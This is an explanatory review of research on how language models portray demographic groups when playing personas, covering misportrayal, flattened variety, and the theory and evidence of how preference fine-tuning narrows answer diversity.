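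In July and August 2023, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, the same questions. Each model answered each question 100 times per persona. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked about political topics on which the groups tend to differ, such as immigration and gun regulation. The rest were annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. All answers were free text, and the researchers removed phrases that revealed the identity, such as "as a woman", before comparing them.

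### Who writes the texts that name a group?

Wang and colleagues expected the models to sound like outsiders because of their training text. Authors rarely state their race, gender or disability, so most of what group members write doesn't identify them as members. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of writers, and its members mention the identity ten times as often as other people do. Members then make 20 mentions for every 98 by outsiders, or about 17% of the total. A model that learns what usually follows the group's label will therefore learn mostly from outsiders.

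The researchers suggest that this affects some groups more than others. White Americans rarely mention their own race because people treat it as the norm, so a text that mentions someone's whiteness often comes from somebody else. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may have the same problem because other people discuss them so often.

### Measuring whom an answer resembles

The researchers turned each answer into an embedding. For every simulated answer, they then found the most similar answer from a group member and the most similar imitation from an outsider. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20, that simulated answer is closer to the outsider's. Over 100 simulated answers, the test statistic is:

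t = (d_member − d_outsider) / √(s²_member/100 + s²_outsider/100)

Here d is the average distance to the nearest human answer of each kind, and s is the standard deviation of those distances. A value above about 2 means the model is significantly closer to the outsiders.

Five other measures check the result. One uses the average distance to all the human answers instead of the distance to the nearest one, and two repeat these calculations using shared words instead of embeddings. The last two compare five-point ratings of the content, such as ratings of how challenging an answer makes life in America seem. People rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

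Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons per persona for the question about living with the identity, and 48 for the two political questions combined. The table shows in how many the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Persona | Living with the identity | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
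| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models also tended to sound like outsiders when they played women (26 of 48) or members of Generation Z (27 of 48). When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

The annotation tasks showed no such effect. A persona made little difference to how a model explained whether a message was toxic, and group members and outsiders also gave similar explanations.

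### How strong is the evidence?

The counts are less decisive than they look, because the six measures all use the same answers and tend to agree. More importantly, human members and outsiders often did not differ significantly, so simulated answers being closer to one group may mean little. Members and outsiders differed more clearly for some groups, including Black people and Black women, but Wang and colleagues do not single out those personas as misportrayed.

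Some participants also seem to have used chatbots. One of the researchers read the answers about living with four of the identities and marked those that looked machine-written:

| Identity | Members' answers | Outsiders' imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Non-binary people | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Men | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Millennials | 7 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

Even a few such answers could affect the nearest-neighbour measure, since a chatbot's text is likely to resemble another chatbot's. They would make the models look more like outsiders for women and non-binary people, who are both on the misportrayed list, and less like outsiders for men and Millennials, who are not. This pattern may be a coincidence, and nobody checked the answers for White people or people with impaired vision this way.

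The measure based on average distance has another weakness. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine distance between simulated and human answers is:

average distance = ½ × (squared distance between the two averages + variance of simulated answers + variance of human answers)

If members' answers vary more than outsiders' imitations, this distance will be larger for members, even when the model's average answer is equally close to both. Some apparent misportrayal could therefore arise because imitators, like models, write more uniformly than real members.

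The study gives reasonable evidence that the models sounded like outsiders for a few identities, particularly when the question was about the identity itself. It doesn't show this for most groups.

### Less variety within every group

The second main result is much more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than group members on every question, by nearly every measure. Wang and colleagues call this flattening, a form of variance compression in free text. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. Chen and colleagues use "flattening" for a loss of differences between groups, but the simulations they tested exaggerated those differences.

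When playing non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated answers. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about social expectations of who qualifies as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues blame the lack of variety on a training objective that rewards the most likely text, although later stages of training could also cause it.

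### Names, temperature and other personas

Names might work better than labels if the problem is that labels come from outsiders, because authors often sign their texts. The researchers tested this with two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, replacing "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre", for example. Names often moved the Black personas' answers closer to those of group members, though not for Black men on Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and women.

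That last result doesn't fit the explanation well, because if White people rarely write about being White, a name should be especially useful for simulating them. Switching from labels to names also changed the instructions, from "speak from the perspective of" a group member to "speak exactly like" the named person. In a separate check with one persona and one question, a similar change of wording noticeably altered GPT-3.5's answers, so the names may not account for all of the improvement.

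Names also can't convey blindness and usually can't convey a non-binary identity, and personas with these traits had some of the worst results. Even where names reduce stereotypes, they don't necessarily make opinions more accurate. When Lutz and colleagues used an interview format in the tests described earlier, the best model's average distance from real survey answers was 0.14 with a surname and 0.12 with an explicit label.

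Raising the temperature did little to increase variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense such as invented words and broken phrases. Its answers contained more unusual words than people's did, but they were still less varied by the other three measures. The researchers tried this only on the four combinations of race and gender.

The study also considered a more modest use of personas, producing a wide range of ideas without claiming to represent anyone. The models suggested harms that might come from an app for renting other people's personalities, discussed chatbots in therapy and replied to a friend who was moving to another planet. Some personas had a race, gender, age or disability, while others had a political leaning, a Myers-Briggs personality type, a star sign or a short random biography that might mention a cat and a favorite meal.

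Every model reached its widest range of answers without demographic personas. Random biographies gave the widest range on three of the four models, partly because the answers repeated details from the biography. Star signs also gave a wide range on one model, so a wide range of answers need not resemble the range among real people.

Wang and colleagues prefer these alternatives because demographic personas can essentialize identity, presenting it as a fixed, inborn trait that determines how someone thinks and speaks. When responding as a Black woman, Llama 2 began most of its answers with "Oh, girl". GPT-4 greeted a friend with "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

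But removing every sign of identity wouldn't satisfy everyone. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) interviewed 12 users of AI companions about characters with racial identities. Some users disliked overt racial signals but expected culturally distinctive replies. Users also disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes.

### Does this apply to newer models?

Wang and colleagues tested models that are now more than three years old, two of which were small even then. They expect the problems to last as long as models learn to predict ordinary online text, but they make no claim about models trained on text labelled with its author's identity. Later studies have tested parts of this prediction, but none of those below compares group members, outsiders imitating them and a current model on the same open-ended questions.

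Simulated group members differ most clearly from real ones in their upbeat tone. When Bombieri and colleagues had models write posts as disabled people, between 96% and nearly 100% of each model's posts were positive, while 53% of the 1,250 real posts were negative. Words such as "job", "pain" and "doctor" were more typical of the real posts, and "community" and "journey" of the simulated ones. The real posts came from Reddit forums, including one about depression, so they may skew negative if people go there when things are bad. The study also had no imitations by non-disabled people, so we can't tell whether the cheerful tone reflects an outsider's view or how chatbots usually write.

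Asking a model to play a group member can produce quite different results from asking it what members think. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what came to mind. Some participants gave their own associations, and others predicted those of a group, such as Republicans or introverts. The models GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks. The researchers measured how often a classifier correctly identified which of two groups a set of words belonged to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

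| Source of the words | Party | Gender | City or country | Introvert or extrovert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49% | 54% | 51% | 60% |
| People, predicting a group | 65% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini, playing a member | 51% | 51% | 56% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting a group | 90% | 85% | 95% | nearly 100% |

When GPT-4o mini played a Republican or a Democrat, its answers had almost no partisan pattern, much like real people's. Its predictions about the two groups were far more stereotyped than human predictions, and their content differed from what people said in either task. So a persona doesn't automatically produce an outsider's stereotype, at least for unfamiliar images. A model's stereotypes also may not match those of human outsiders.

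A persona can also change a model's answers too little for them to sound like anyone in particular. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether simulated American partisans answer as real members would or as their opponents imagine. Real Democrats rate the Democratic Party's morality, intelligence and similar traits 1.63 points higher than Republicans do. Five base models given short persona descriptions produced gaps of only 0.05 to 0.69 points. Long invented life stories raised the gaps to between 0.70 and 1.26 points.

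The small gaps are not good evidence of misportrayal. People tend to overestimate how hostile the other party is, so an outsider's imitation of a partisan should be too harsh, but these imitations were too mild. Similarly, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that on Pew Research Center survey questions, replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real views. Race had the weakest effect.

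The best evidence for newer models comes from annotation. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

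A model can beat small samples of real people without being very accurate, because small samples are unreliable. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, one person's yes-or-no rating has a mean squared error of 0.25 as an estimate of that share. Averaging four ratings reduces the error to 0.0625, which is the squared error of an estimate that is off by 25 percentage points.

The result fits the lack of misportrayal in the 2023 annotation tasks, but it covers only averages, not disagreement within a group. People were also better than most of the models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ over particular comments. Amin and colleagues compared four pairs of models, and in all four, turning on reasoning mode moved the estimates for non-binary people further from the truth, so newer reasoning models aren't necessarily better at this.

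### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues also have an ethical objection to replacing people with simulations. They draw on a 1991 essay by the philosopher Linda Alcoff, "The Problem of Speaking for Others". When outsiders speak for a marginalized group, they can drown out its members and reinforce the hierarchy that gave outsiders more say. For instance, parents and carers of autistic people have often argued for medical treatment, while autistic people may want accommodations and less stigma. Designers have put blindfolds on sighted people instead of asking blind people to test their products. Using simulated blind respondents could repeat that mistake on a much larger scale.

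Replacing group members with simulations is most harmful for questions about what living with an identity is like, because only members can answer them. Identity also influences answers to opinion polls, but it isn't what gives those answers authority, and it matters even less in many annotation tasks.

This harm depends on who is being spoken for as well as on how wrong the simulation is, so the size of the measured error is a poor guide to it. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that misportrayal falls hardest on marginalized identities, but the White persona had the highest count on the question about living with an identity. White Americans have no comparable history of others speaking in their place.

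Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not fully answer the objection, because researchers would still be deciding whom they no longer need to ask. The opposite view also has some force, since nobody is heard when a survey is too expensive to run. Wang and colleagues accept this and allow several exceptions. Simulations may be justified when they supplement real participants, as in a pilot study, when recruiting people would cost too much, or when the material would distress participants. They also accept simulations for some annotation tasks and the use of personas to broaden a list of ideas.

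Evaluations of a simulated group can also rely on people outside that group. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined simulated people with Down syndrome by interviewing ten caregivers and healthcare professionals. They conclude that such work needs methods that involve people with Down syndrome and reflect how varied their lives are.

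Some simulation tools have the model describe how a group member might behave instead of speaking as that person. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents such a tool for designing interfaces that suit neurodivergent people, who think and process information differently. Its language model describes how someone might use the interface, and designers can edit the description to see how their assumptions change the outcome of a fixed task.

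## Why would preference fine-tuning narrow a model's answers?

A base model's training minimizes cross-entropy, a measure of error that is lowest when the model gets the spread of answers right. Wang and colleagues nonetheless blame this objective for flattening, which would mean that every model trained to predict text flattens people, with or without further training. Preference fine-tuning creates a much stronger pressure towards a single answer.

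### Does predicting text favor the likeliest answer?

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a model that gives probability q to an answer whose true share is p:

cross-entropy = −Σ p × log₂ q

Suppose that 80% of the training texts continue with "agree" and 20% with "disagree".

| Model's probability of "agree" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 99% | 1.34 bits |
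| 100% | infinite |

The model that is 99% sure of "agree" does worse than one that tosses a coin, because every "disagree" costs it 6.6 bits. In general, cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true answers plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

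Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a limit on lost variety. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and prove that:

|collision(people) − collision(model)| ≤ √KL(people‖model)

For the 80–20 split, the human collision probability is 0.68. If the divergence is 0.01 (in natural logarithms), the model's can't exceed 0.78.

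A model trained on limited data can give answers that are too uniform or too varied. Suppose half of all training runs learn that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the other half learn 40%. The runs are right on average, but in each one the chance that two flips match, called the collision probability, is 0.52 instead of 0.50. Systematic errors can outweigh this effect and make answers too varied. Skobelev and colleagues found both outcomes in small models trained on artificial languages. They also trained four chat models on real survey answers, using ordinary cross-entropy. Three of the four began with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human ones, and with enough data all four came close to the human level.

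A base model may still have the wrong spread of answers for a simulated population, because it learns the distribution of its training text rather than of public opinion. Its loss is also averaged over all that text. Survey answers that follow a description of a person are a tiny part of the text, so the model can predict them badly and still have a low overall loss.

Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that flattening occurs even in models that have not gone through alignment. According to the model card, Cognitive Computations' *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored*, the developer trained LLaMA 7B on example responses after removing those that moralized. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the model is not a base model. Its uniform answers suggest that flattening doesn't require preference fine-tuning, but they can't show that pretraining causes it. If a chatbot wrote the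 example responses, as was common in 2023, the model may have learned its uniformity from them.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of the answers

The reward model in preference fine-tuning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links raters' choices to each answer's reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and A's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The rewards therefore still reflect the size of the majority.

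The next step can discard that information. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that 51% of raters prefer. A model trained only for the highest average reward would give that answer every time, because mixing in any other answer would lower the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same point about a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

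Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the version that has had only supervised fine-tuning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible model, define a new distribution over answers y:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives:

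objective = β × ln Z − β × KL(model‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the second is at best zero, when the model equals π*. So π* is the optimum, for DPO as well as for RLHF. Z cancels when two answers are compared:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [share preferring A / share preferring B]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and a 60% majority prefers A. At β = 1, the fine-tuned model outputs A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7 to 1, so the model outputs A 98.3% of the time.

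| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result in the form π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They also suggest that a trained model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people hardly care which. The table shows that this depends on β, since a 51% preference has a modest effect when β is 0.1 and an extreme one when β is 0.01.

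Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost ignores minority preferences. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it. Stopping the training early can't fully remove the bias, because the training target is skewed. Even β = 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model is neutral. If the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, the trained model will give A 86% of the time.

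*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, every answer the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. "Collapse" is therefore not literally accurate, but in the 80–20 case at β = 0.1, the minority answer would appear about once in a million outputs, so a simulated survey of ordinary size would almost certainly not contain it.

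### Would a different penalty help?

The usual penalty measures KL(model‖reference), known as the reverse divergence. It has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution, so a natural remedy is to swap the two and use the forward divergence, KL(reference‖model). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the swap is no automatic cure. It changes the optimum to:

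π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. By this formula, the 60% majority becomes 89% of outputs at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01, a smaller increase than before.

Xiao and colleagues likewise find that replacing the usual penalty with any f-divergence, a broad family that includes both directions of KL divergence, does not remove the bias. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about using this family to train models on reasoning problems, and argue that researchers have largely overlooked it. Both can be right, since a penalty may preserve more variety without preserving the correct proportions.

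### How far the formula applies to simulated respondents

The percentages in the formula are shares of raters' votes for the better reply, and they needn't match the share of people who hold an opinion. A rater who dislikes a policy may still prefer the reply that defends it more clearly. Raters of ordinary chatbot conversations seldom judge survey answers given in a persona, so much of the narrowing in simulations would have to carry over from other kinds of prompts.

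The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Actual training may stop well short of that point, so actual models can be less extreme. In the European data described earlier, GPT-5-mini gave different answers about 30% of the time when given the same persona and question. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

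Other parts of training can narrow the answers further. A network can't represent every distribution exactly, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small β is then especially harmful. When two imperfect models are compared, the objective multiplies any difference in their share of acceptable answers by 1/β. A model that repeats one safe answer can therefore score higher than a model that keeps the reference's variety but makes slightly more mistakes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists further causes that researchers have proposed, including the network's architecture and the way a common algorithm, PPO, limits each update. It also proposes its own cause, that accumulated variance degrades the target distribution over long training.

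### When raters prefer familiar text

If raters are truly indifferent between two answers, the rewards are equal and the reference model's ratio survives at any β, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that familiarity often breaks such ties. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tendency typicality bias, and add it to the reward:

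r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the extra weight that raters give to text a base model considers probable. Dividing the new term by β and taking the exponential turns it into π_ref(y)^(α/β), so the optimum becomes:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose the reference model gives three such answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the power is 4, and raising the probabilities to that power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 87%, 11% and 2%. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.25 to whole answers, except that it is now part of the model.

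The same sharpening could distort differences between groups, though less severely than always taking the most probable answer does. Raising each answer's probability to the power of 4 and rescaling turns "yes" shares of 45% and 55% into 31% and 69%, but it pushes shares of 80% and 90% both above 99%. If typicality bias carries over to answers given in a persona, it could therefore help explain why simulations exaggerate some group differences and erase others.

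To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more helpful response was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

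These estimates support the direction of the effect much better than its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but their derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, the fitted value therefore implies a power of 1 + α/(Lβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that is 6.7 for a single token but only 1.06 for a hundred. The bias can still matter in long answers, because training amplifies whatever raters reward. At β = 0.1, odds of 1.42 become a factor of about 33.

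Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A base model may well assign a lower probability to a rambling response than to a clear one, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for clarity. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five base models and found that the preferred response was more probable 54% to 62% of the time. This check didn't hold correctness constant, and one of the datasets used judgments from GPT-4 instead of people.

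If this account is right, the model can still give less typical answers, but with reduced probability. Zhang and colleagues try to recover these answers through prompting, while other researchers change the training.

### Training objectives that keep more variety

Xiao and colleagues' method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the entropy of the model's answers. The optimum is then proportional to e^r(y), which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry shares, so a 60% preference becomes 60% of the outputs. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, so in practice they apply a variant restricted to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, where 0 would be a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT 1.3B, so much of the mismatch remained.

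The size of the bonus matters because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, entropy bonuses have the same exponential problem as KL penalties. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, preference matching would again turn the 60% majority into 98.3%.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the penalty into its two parts:

−β × KL(model‖reference) = β × entropy of the model + β × average of ln π_ref

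The first part favors variety, and the second favors text that the reference model considers probable. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, written here as τ. The optimum becomes:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) × p^(1/τ)

Setting τ = β gives ordinary preference fine-tuning, while τ = 1 weights answers in proportion to the raters' votes. A larger τ would also counteract typicality bias, because the reference model's probabilities are raised to the power (α + β)/τ. In the example with three answers, τ = 0.4 would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

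Raising τ above β works like raising the temperature for whole answers, so their ranking stays the same. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time and can change their ranking. When Slocum and colleagues had a DPO model write stories about a doctor, it often reused the same name, and at temperature 1.4 it produced strings of non-words. Their method added variety with much less damage.

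GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every answer whose reward passes a threshold and raises the rewards of the rarer ones until all of them are equally probable at the optimum. This is useful for finding many solutions to a problem, but wrong for simulating a population. If 80% of people hold one acceptable opinion and 20% hold another, MARA trains the model towards giving each opinion half the time.

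*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a term that pulls the model's probabilities towards a target based on the rewards. The term was designed for reasoning problems, and what it preserves depends on that target.

The table compares the optimum of each method with an explicit formula. It assumes that 60% of raters prefer A to B, that the reference model gives A 80% of the time, and that β is 0.1 where it applies.

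| Objective | A's share | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 99.6% | Some probability for every answer |
| Soft Preference Learning, τ = 0.2 | 93.8% | The ranking of answers under the standard penalty |
| Soft Preference Learning, τ = 1 | 63.3% | Roughly the raters' proportions |
| Preference matching | 60% | Exactly the raters' proportions |
| MARA, if both answers pass | 50% | Equal coverage of good answers |

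In practice, Slocum and colleagues got their best results between the standard setting and τ = 1, because quality fell when τ was too high. They suggest noise in the votes is one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's preference data, and much of this may be random error. Favoring the majority filters out both random errors and real differences of opinion, and the two can't be told apart from the votes alone.

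## Which stage of training removes the variety?

In theory, preference fine-tuning can make a model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. But most models go through supervised fine-tuning first, and that stage may already remove much of the variety.

### Early comparisons

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with respondents to Pew surveys, recording the probability each model gave to each answer option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, often put nearly all its probability on one answer. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The study compared finished models, so it couldn't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

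Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on tasks such as summarizing online posts. According to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), RLHF reduced variety both among repeated outputs for one input and between outputs for different inputs. In a simulated survey, the first loss would make one persona repeat itself, and the second would make different personas sound alike.

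Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, moved closer to simulated populations. They asked 150 simulated people per model which color they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "optimism", and asked each one twice. If everyone shares the same vague association, one person's two answers will differ about as much as two people's answers do. If people have distinct associations, each person will be more consistent. The diversity score for a word is therefore the average over people of:

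|difference between one person's two answers − difference between people's answers| / √2

Real people averaged 15.82, and no model came close to that. The researchers also asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and used the answers to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each. Among real people, that probability rose from 0.43 for animals to 0.69 for politicians, but among the models it generally did not rise.

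The study compared five pairs of small models, generally one with preference fine-tuning and one without. Preference fine-tuning lowered the color score by 0.495 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079. Both effects were statistically significant, but the drop in color score was only about 3% of the human score. In some pairs, the two models came from different developers, so their supervised training differed too. The only base model, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers to analyze, so the results don't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

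### One model family, stage by stage

Ziaei filled that gap by following Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turn it into Tulu 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each version answered six questions from the World Values Survey while playing the role of real respondents from twelve countries, for a total of 10,000 answers. The personas were about 60 words long and covered age, gender, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and two broad dimensions of values.

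Ziaei calculated the SD ratio for each question in each country, and the table gives the averages.

| Version | Exact answers | SD ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| DPO version, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

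Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio by 0.63, and DPO raised it by 0.05. The large loss of spread came with a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. None of the first four versions was as accurate as giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which would have been right 52.6% of the time.

The loss was also larger for non-Western countries. The base model's ratio was 1.21 for five Western countries and 1.22 for seven others, including Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratios were 0.81 and 0.43, and most of that gap remained after the later stages. Ziaei found similar gaps in every other developer's tuned models except the Qwen 3.5 9B family, where the gap was at most 0.08. The non-Western countries may have less text in the training data, but the study didn't measure this.

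These results are weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning than they seem. Ziaei ran the main tests at temperature 0, so the output would be the same even if DPO raised the probability of a model's top answer from 60% to 98%. These tests therefore can't detect the sharpening that theory predicts.

At temperature 0, nearly all the spread must also come from differences between personas. Ziaei estimated that a perfect predictor would have an SD ratio of only 0.31, so the base model's 1.22 must come largely from exaggerated or irrelevant reactions to the personas. Its overall distribution was still closer to the human one than that of any other model in the study.

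The base model also received a different prompt, because it has no chat format. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that chat formats can reduce variety on their own, so part of the drop may come from the format rather than the training.

### Further training on survey answers

Ziaei then trained the DPO version of Tulu 3 on answers to 15 other questions from the same survey. Each training pair contained a respondent's real answer, marked as preferred, and someone else's different answer to the same question. Accuracy rose by 8.2 percentage points, making this the most accurate model in the study. The overall distribution also improved, but the SD ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

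Its ratio was 0.87 for Great Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, its answers varied less than a perfect predictor's would have, so it missed differences that could be predicted from the personas. One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o, without any survey training, also answered 1 for every respondent.

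Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% of answers, so the model gave its top answer a probability of about 96% on average, even though that answer was right only 58% of the time. Theory predicts this kind of sharpening. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, which would turn a 60% majority into more than 99.9% of the outputs if the starting model were neutral. But Ziaei didn't repeat the temperature test on earlier versions of Tulu 3, so it is unclear how much the developers' own DPO stage had already sharpened the answers.

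Ziaei trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the same survey questions using four methods, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Training on survey answers | Exact answers | SD ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
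| Reinforcement learning, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

DPO reduced the spread about twice as much as supervised fine-tuning did, though the two confidence intervals overlap. It also brought the overall distribution closer to the human one. The last method rewarded each answer according to how common it was among humans, in an attempt to teach the model the human distribution. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.67, so the model maximizes its reward by answering A every time.

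The slight loss after supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily contradict Skobelev and colleagues, who found that the same kind of training brought models close to human variety. They measured how often two sampled answers match, which depends on all of a model's probabilities. At temperature 0, even a model with perfect probabilities would look too uniform.

Ziaei also tried to restore some spread by sending one question in twenty to the Qwen model that had no survey training. This raised the SD ratio of the combined answers from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. Although Ziaei calls this Qwen model "unaligned", its developer had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much variety a true base model could restore.

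### Evidence that the preference stage matters more

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times, and Liu grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions for a base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Average next-token entropy fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 and then to 0.776, so about 70% of the drop occurred at the DPO stage.

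Later papers have turned this into a general rule. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Liu for the claim that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. Liu's results are less uniform. Even after all its training, a smaller version of Tulu 3 gave ten similar answers on only 0.5% of questions. It had lost almost no variety by this measure, whereas the larger version lost half its spread in Ziaei's survey test. The two measures are very different. Liu's counts only questions where variety has disappeared completely, so a model could lose half its variety without affecting the count.

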